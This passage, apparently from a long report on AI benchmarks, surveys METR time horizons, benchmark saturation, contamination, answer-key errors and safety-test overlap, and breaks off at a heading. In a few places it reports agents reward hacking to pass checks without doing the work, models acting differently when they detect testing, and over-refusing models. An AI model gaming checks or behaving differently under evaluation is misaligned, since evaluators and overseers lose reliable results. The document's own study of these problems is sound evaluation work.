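One objection to such benchmarks is that they take thousands of hours to build and models soon become too capable for them to be useful. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. On the hardest third of the first FrontierCode, the best score was 13.4% when the benchmark launched in June 2026, and Fable 5 reached 29.3% the same month. Cognition replaced the benchmark within five months. Loss doesn't become obsolete in this way, and measuring it takes almost no effort.

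The cost of these benchmarks depends on how much of the grading a program can do. A benchmark such as SWE-bench takes a lot of work to build, but anyone can then score a new model for little more than the cost of running it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index need people to grade every new model. AI can do some of this work, although the Remote Labor Index shows the danger of using it for the final verdict. AI seems more useful for finding mistakes in the tasks. Cognition has Devin look for ways to cheat the grading criteria, and one of its checking agents found a security hole in code that an open-source project had already merged.

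Keeping items private slows contamination. Cognition doesn't publish its FrontierCode tasks, but the projects behind them are public, so a model may have seen the original fix in training or may find it online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs score zero if the model consulted a source that contains the solution. In version 2.0, the reference solution for 80% of the tasks also differs from the change the project merged, so a model that has memorised that change isn't guaranteed to pass. However, outsiders can't check private items for unfair tests, and it was outsiders who found several faults in SWE-bench by inspecting its public items.

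Replacing the items separates the models' scores again, as the wider spread on FrontierCode 2.0 shows, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower on the new version even though the model had not become worse. Running the same eight models on both versions makes it possible to link the two scales, much as Epoch's index links benchmarks through the models they share.

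*Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast with two of the organisation's benchmark builders, argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems. A saturated test still shows that models can do its tasks, provided they haven't memorised the answers. Buyers also don't need a test that lasts for years, because a trial on their own recent jobs, which no developer has seen, only has to show which model to choose this month.

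## Tasks timed against human experts

METR avoids some of the problems of saturation and incomparable scores by ranking tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. People can time a task that no AI can yet do, so the scale extends beyond current models. Researchers can also follow one trend from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2026.

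### Collecting and timing the tasks

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. An easy task might be looking up a fact, and a harder one might be training a classifier. Each task comes with complete instructions and a program that checks the result.

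METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to complete it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours.

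*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The people METR hires have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

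### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts every task in the test suite, usually six to eight times, within time and token limits.

Some agents find ways to get a passing score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and change the scores where necessary. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

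The time an agent spends working doesn't affect its measured time horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a four-hour time horizon may need well under an hour for a task that takes a person four hours.

### From successes to a time horizon

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time:

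P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the task's human time and h is the 50% time horizon. Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), fall by the slope b. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and P is one half. METR's version of the formula uses natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.6/ln 2, or about 0.87.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. A 30-minute task is three doublings shorter, so the log-odds are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is an 86% chance of success.

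| Human time | Doublings from 4 hours | Log-odds | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 shorter | 1.8 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 2 shorter | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 longer | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 longer | −1.2 | 23% |

To find the horizon for another success rate p, solve the formula for t:

t = h · 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/b)

For 80%, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.386. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. Another model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 1 hour 48 minutes, so it would be the better choice for short jobs that nobody will check.

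The 99% horizon in the first case would be 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

METR chooses the h and b that make the observed results most likely. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task on its own, instead of 16 times. To calculate the 95% interval, METR draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve to each sample.

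Even at a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and got mixed results on the rest. More attempts would probably not have helped on the tasks it never solved.

### The 2025 trend and version 1.1

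METR published its first results in March 2025. The 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, tasks were easy to cheat on, or the scoring contained errors. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

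The new suite gave a different rate of progress for recent years:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row agree partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The differences in the other rows come mostly from the choice of tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and admits it had no strict rule for selecting them.

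### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

As models improved, fewer tasks remained that they couldn't do, and the estimates became less certain:

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
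| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours depends on extending the curve far beyond the data. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

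Adding longer tasks makes the estimates more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on version 1.1. But a suite has to keep growing as models improve.

The shape of the curve also matters more near the edge of the suite. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed some of them, and even a few such failures force a shallower slope, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

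A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because, as METR (2026) explains, the two-parameter curve can't fit success rates on short and long tasks separately.

Fitting other reasonable curves reduces recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR also made a fitting mistake that left the slopes slightly too shallow, which inflated some of these horizons by a smaller amount. It corrected the mistake in March 2026.

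The choice of tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, and leaving those out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one of them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation.

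In a discussion of the essay *how to game the metr plot*, one commenter argued that there wasn't enough data for reliable conclusions, because the early interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20. Another replied that many different curves still give an exponential trend. Both points can be right, because a trend over many models can be clear even when the newest model's horizon is uncertain.

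### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended work.

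Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months.

At the new doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between version 1.1's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The new doubling time therefore fits the faster growth METR had already seen and isn't evidence of further acceleration.

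METR also tested work that depends on judgment and matters for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results fit the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

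The evaluation-design result is striking, but its meaning depends on what METR counts as "useful". People's first drafts of evaluations are often unusable too, so the result should be compared with how many human proposals the same researchers would accept without knowing who wrote them. A task like this is also hard to place on a time-horizon chart, because there are no successes to fit a curve to if models always fail, and the human completion time isn't well defined if experts disagree about what counts as success.

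### Clean tasks and ordinary work

The most common objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are unrealistic. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves were very different. Nathan Witkin, who wrote a long critique of the time horizon chart, argues in a comment published by Transformer that the benchmarks in those fields have the same faults. He says that annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are also artificial, and AI companies tune their models for all of these benchmarks. On this view, the similar trends in other fields don't independently confirm the original one.

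Witkin is right that the errors may be shared. But tuning can't explain the whole trend, because METR published its tasks long after GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out. Tuning more likely steepened the recent part of the trend.

METR accepts much of the complaint about realism. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, which often involves other people and has no automatic test of success. In the original study, METR rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that agents did worse on messier ones. A later study found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic, much as maintainers reject code that passes its tests. METR therefore says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. The horizon also doesn't convert simply into time saved for a person using the model.

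*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on METR's scale with those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At 80% success, Naam's extrapolated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion.

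A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the factor stayed constant, real work would lag about 18 months behind the chart at the current rate, and both would grow at the same rate. But Naam finds the gap is widening. If that is correct, the chart overstates both the level and the speed of progress on real work.

### Human time and AI difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They gave each task i a difficulty θᵢ and each AI model j an ability αⱼ:

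log-odds of success = αⱼ − βθᵢ

θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

Here β is a slope that all the models share. METR's method is equivalent to making f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth curve that never falls, and estimated it from the results. They also accounted for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to have the same outcome. In the data, a model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

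The estimated curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task is therefore not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one.

Suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 units per doubling in the flat region and by 1 unit per doubling above it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both 3.3 doublings, so the two steps are the same height on METR's chart. But a model needs only 0.33 units more ability for the first step and 3.3 units, ten times as much, for the second. The chart is therefore misleading about the years when the best models were crossing the flat region.

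To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out whole families of tasks and predicted the results on them. Their method did better than METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy, though the differences for most individual models were too small to be certain. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes the earlier horizon estimates more than the latest ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

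Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities αⱼ on a suitably stretched scale and found that these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's numbers may therefore measure general ability on these tasks well, even where they are inaccurate as times.

The straight-line assumption matters more for the future. Difficulty might flatten again or rise steeply for tasks that take weeks, and the older data can't show which. Anyone who adds longer tasks, as METR did in November, needs to redo the check. Human time may also predict very little in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success at understanding videos, and a similar result by Mertens and colleagues for a broad range of paid work.

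Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted four reasonable growth curves to the data from the existing tasks (version 1.1). The curves described past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain. METR compared the times of people who completed the same task and estimated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. The factor is about 4 for expert estimates. If the errors are independent, averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6, but most of the longest tasks in version 1.1 have only an estimate.

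Random errors of this kind inflate the longest recorded times on average, because tasks that somebody overestimated are more likely to end up among them. A model that succeeds on a "20-hour" task may have done only 10 hours' work. METR's rough correction lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Capping every task at 8 hours lowers the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%.

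In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, which made the intervals for the models' horizons 14% wider. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

Leaving out failed attempts has a clearer effect. Suppose two people finish a task in 6 and 10 hours, while two others give up after 12. METR's method gives √(6 × 10), or 7.7 hours, although half the group needed more than 12. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. That increase is about as large as the decrease from METR's correction for overestimated long tasks, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

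The doubling time is much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The arithmetic explains why. If every human time is too short by a factor c, then every horizon is too short by the same factor, and

log₂(c·h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

The trend line moves up by log₂ c and keeps its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about 1.2 doubling times, or a little over four months at the November rate.

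This works only if the error is similar for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be tested with the public data. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks would be too low relative to those for short tasks. The newest models' horizons would be the most underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

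### Recording more than time

Some evaluators have proposed recording several features of each task, because the time a person needs leaves out much of what makes a task hard for AI. A model may easily complete a two-hour task with a clear goal but fail a two-hour task with a vague one. If a suite contains mostly clear tasks because they are easier to build, its time horizons will be longer than those for ordinary work, even if METR times the people accurately.

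Besides human time, benchmarks could also record the value of the result to a client, the time a similar job takes in a real company, and the amount of help a person had to give the AI. Researchers could then test which of these predict success once human time is known. Some plausible features will fail this test. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, for example, the amounts clients paid for freelance programming jobs were only weakly related to difficulty.

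The most practical alternative to human time is the combined cost of human and AI labour. Few programmers still want to spend a week on a task without AI, so purely human times are becoming hard to collect. If benchmarks measured cost instead, programmers could work as they normally do. If a programmer charges $100 an hour and finishes in three hours with $50 of AI use, the task costs $350. The same measure works for teams, and it gives an expert's hour more weight than a beginner's.

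The cost of completing a task falls as AI improves, even though the task stays the same. If a programmer next year needs one hour at $100 and $20 of AI use, the task costs $120. Researchers would have to hold costs fixed for a given period and build a new set of tasks for the next one, which makes a trend over many years harder to follow. A forecast from several features is also harder to interpret, since most people can picture a week of work but not a combination of eight measurements.

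## Audits and reruns of existing benchmarks

METR's time-horizon suite and SWE-bench Verified both contained faulty items that their builders found only later. Other researchers have checked how common such faults are, either by reviewing many benchmarks or by rerunning models on corrected or reworded questions.

### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They started with 46,114 papers and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each, such as how it defined the ability it tested and where its items came from.

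About 78% of the papers defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took their items only from the data that was easiest to get. Such data can mislead. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses easy numbers, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger ones. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

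The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), concluded that many tests "lack scientific rigour". That describes the papers fairly, but a careless paper can describe a sound test, and the 53.4% includes both weak and strong evidence. The experts' answers also involved judgement. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which for a yes-or-no question means agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences.

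Bean and colleagues drew up eight recommendations and, as an example, applied them to GSM8K, the school mathematics test:

| Recommendation | What builders should do | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | State what the test covers and leaves out, and score separate skills separately | Clear definition, but reading and reasoning share one score |
| Measure only that ability | Check that the answer format or an unrelated skill doesn't decide the result | Slips in arithmetic count as failures of reasoning unless the tester supplies a calculator |
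| Choose representative items | Sample from the whole range of relevant tasks and include rewordings | Varied questions that people checked, but no rewordings |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report what came from older tests and how the results differ | No problem, since the builders wrote new questions |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for it and hold some items back | No items held back |
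| Use statistics | Justify the number of items and report uncertainty | Large sample, several runs, standard deviations |
| Analyse errors | Find out why models fail | No error analysis |
| Justify validity | Explain why the tasks represent the ability | Comparison with older tests, but no account of how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but citing a GSM8K score as evidence of logical reasoning in general is a problem.

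*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks, drawn from many academic fields. It includes only work that is mainly about the limitations of benchmarks, so it is a good catalogue of objections but can't show how many benchmarks they apply to.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

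saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when the scores clearly separate the top five models. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which is high saturation under the paper's classification.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. Suppose the top five models score between 75% and 80% on 500 items. The ordinary standard error of the gap is 2.6 points, which gives an index of 0.03. But they replaced the number of items with its square root, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. This treats the 500 items as about 22, which raises the standard error to 12.5 points and the index to 0.85. When they tried the true number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of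 five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their results are therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting the saturated ones.

Age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link with number of items is partly built into the saturation index, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping items private can't stop models from getting better at the task, and it made no visible difference to saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence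 against the practice.

A benchmark may be saturated because models have mastered it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the ARC puzzles. If the best models all stop at 80%, though, the remaining items either are too hard for them or contain errors.

### Errors in the answer key

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. To make grading mechanical, the researchers supplied values for the physical quantities, so each answer is a number instead of a formula with many equivalent forms.

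GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly. At first the researchers thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Two other questions didn't specify a convention, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

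Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. When a model that gets half the questions right disagrees with the key, the model is correct only about 5% of the time. For a model that gets 98% right, the figure is about 71%. Benchmark builders who automatically count every disagreement against the model will therefore underrate the best models most.

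Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, checked six existing physics benchmarks. Physicists reviewed questions from their own fields that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently got wrong, and decided where the fault lay:

| Benchmark | Faulty question or answer key | Faulty grading | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
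| PHYBench (up to olympiad level) | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt (research problems) | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 apparent errors (6%) were the model's mistakes. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the key gives √6·P/18. These are equal, but the grading program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model's answer a score of zero. A CritPt problem about magnetism didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

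After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% on HLE-Physics and from 32% to 88% on CritPt. When CritPt appeared, before the corrections, The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro had scored only 9.1% and concluded from the results that leading models were far from being autonomous scientists.

The two rises have different causes. On HLE-Physics, most of the gain comes from removing 86 of the 202 questions. The physicists had reviewed only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt in a separate run. Nobody checked the other 104, so if the answer key is wrong and the model gave the same wrong answer, it is still marked correct. The corrected score may therefore be a little too high.

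On CritPt, the physicists reviewed 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score on these 56 would have been at most about 40%, even if they included every problem it had solved. In the new test, it scored 83% before anyone reworded a question. The official solutions are private, so Ansari and colleagues graded against their own. They also ran the model as an agent with tools. Their data can't separate the effects of the solutions, the grading and the setup on the score.

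Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) gives a much lower figure, estimating that 5% of the thousands of benchmarks evaluated could have serious flaws. The physics figures are higher partly because the reviewers checked questions that a strong model had failed, where faults were most likely. OpenAI did the same with SWE-bench Verified.

The model also made real mistakes. On one HLE-Physics question, it correctly found the three numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. On other questions, it overlooked a special case that the question allowed, or applied a published result where its conditions didn't hold. A physicist who uses the model could check for these specific errors, which an average score would not reveal.

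Research involves more than answering well-defined questions correctly. Ansari and colleagues also set similar agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them. Chandra and colleagues think, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents choose uninteresting problems and are slow to switch to an easier one when they get stuck.

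### What safety tests have in common

Safety tests have the extra problem that there is no agreed answer to "how safe is this model?" In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

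The eight benchmarks therefore overlap a great deal, and passing several of them isn't independent confirmation that a model is safe. The first factor also needs careful interpretation, because a model that refuses nearly everything would do well on a test that only counts refusals of harmful requests but would be useless to a nurse asking about a dangerous dose.

Combining several safety benchmarks into one score may not produce a reliable measure. *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that the ranking of six models reversed depending on the benchmark. It estimates the reliability of a combined safety score (the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between models) at zero. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on so few models, and the 95% interval runs up to 0.75. The essay also describes an experiment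 with prompts. Neutral instructions in the scaffold had almost no effect on results in a test of social bias, but instructions to look for bias made them worse. A developer who adds such an instruction as a safeguard should test whether it works.

### Rewording the questions

Contamination is hard to find by searching for copies of test items. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by agents, cites research showing that a search for matching text misses paraphrased items, and that models can also pick up a benchmark's content from other datasets derived from it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a more thorough check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

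Outsiders usually can't see a model's training data, so they test for contamination by writing new questions and checking whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues cite a rerun of GSM8K in which models did significantly worse on new but similar questions. Contamination is the likely explanation, provided the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

Another approach is to keep a benchmark's questions and change their format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared open models from before and after November 2023, adjusting for pretraining compute. They tested the models on the same questions in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, as Bhagia and colleagues did, and by having the model pick a letter.

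| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, full-text answers | Newer models' lead, lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |

The newer models' advantage on MMLU nearly disappeared when the questions had no answer letters, so these models were probably better at multiple-choice tests and not much more knowledgeable. If they had memorised the answers, the advantage should have appeared with or without letters. A search for copied questions could not have detected this skill at multiple-choice tests, because models can acquire it without seeing the benchmark's questions.

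### Tools, attempts and the lower bound

A score also depends on what the tester allows the model to do. Chandra and colleagues ran five agents with and without access to the web:

| Agent | Correct out of 50, with web | Correct out of 50, without web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

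These differences are within the noise of a single run. GLM did better without the web largely because, in the run with web access, the agent made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through. Opus failed one problem with web access because it repeatedly hit the limit on output length, but solved it in the run without access. Many of the problems need formulas from specialist papers, so the models must have learned much of that literature in training, which explains why web access had little effect on average.

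The number of attempts has a larger effect, especially for weaker models. On the corrected HLE-Physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol answered 79% correctly on an average attempt and solved 91% at least once in four attempts. For GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open model, the figures were 51% and 78%. Changing the prompt format can have an even larger effect, as in the 76-point swing that Apollo Research cited.

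The ability that interests a safety tester is usually the best that anybody could get out of the model. Let S(e) be the model's true success rate with setup e, which includes the prompt, tools, scaffold and computing budget. Then

C = max S(e), taken over all possible setups e

A tester who tries only one setup, e₀, measures S(e₀), which can't exceed C. The score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and a weak setup makes that bound loose. If a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks with a poor scaffold, a competent attacker might get it to solve 60%.

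The bound holds only if the successes are real. A leaked answer key, a lenient grader, or luck on a small number of items can push the score above what the model can do. Evaluators should therefore inspect the model's work when a score is surprisingly high, and improve the setup when it is surprisingly low.

Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that if models then behave differently, the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

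### Why rankings can survive bad scores

Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He thinks they are broken but fixable, and he studies how they drove progress despite their flaws. The best-known case is ImageNet, an image recognition test. In 2012 a neural network beat all other methods on it by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning.

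Small changes to ImageNet's pictures could lower models' scores considerably. But *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) cites several studies in which the models that did best on ImageNet also did best on other image tests, and kept their order even when researchers changed the dataset heavily. A researcher choosing which of two methods to develop further only needs to know which one ranks higher.

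Errors in an answer key can lower every model's score without changing the ranking. Suppose three models would score 90%, 80% and 70% with a correct key, but a fifth of the key is wrong and each model loses credit on a fifth of its correct answers. They would then score 72%, 64% and 56%.

The physics audit tests this argument. On its three expert-written benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the same order before and after the corrections, although their scores rose by 24 to 55 points. On PHYBench, however, Gemini led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points before the corrections and was level with it afterwards. A flaw leaves the ranking unchanged only if it affects all the models about equally. PHYBench's old grading program had penalised correct answers for their form, which evidently lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score more than Gemini's.

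### Training on the test task

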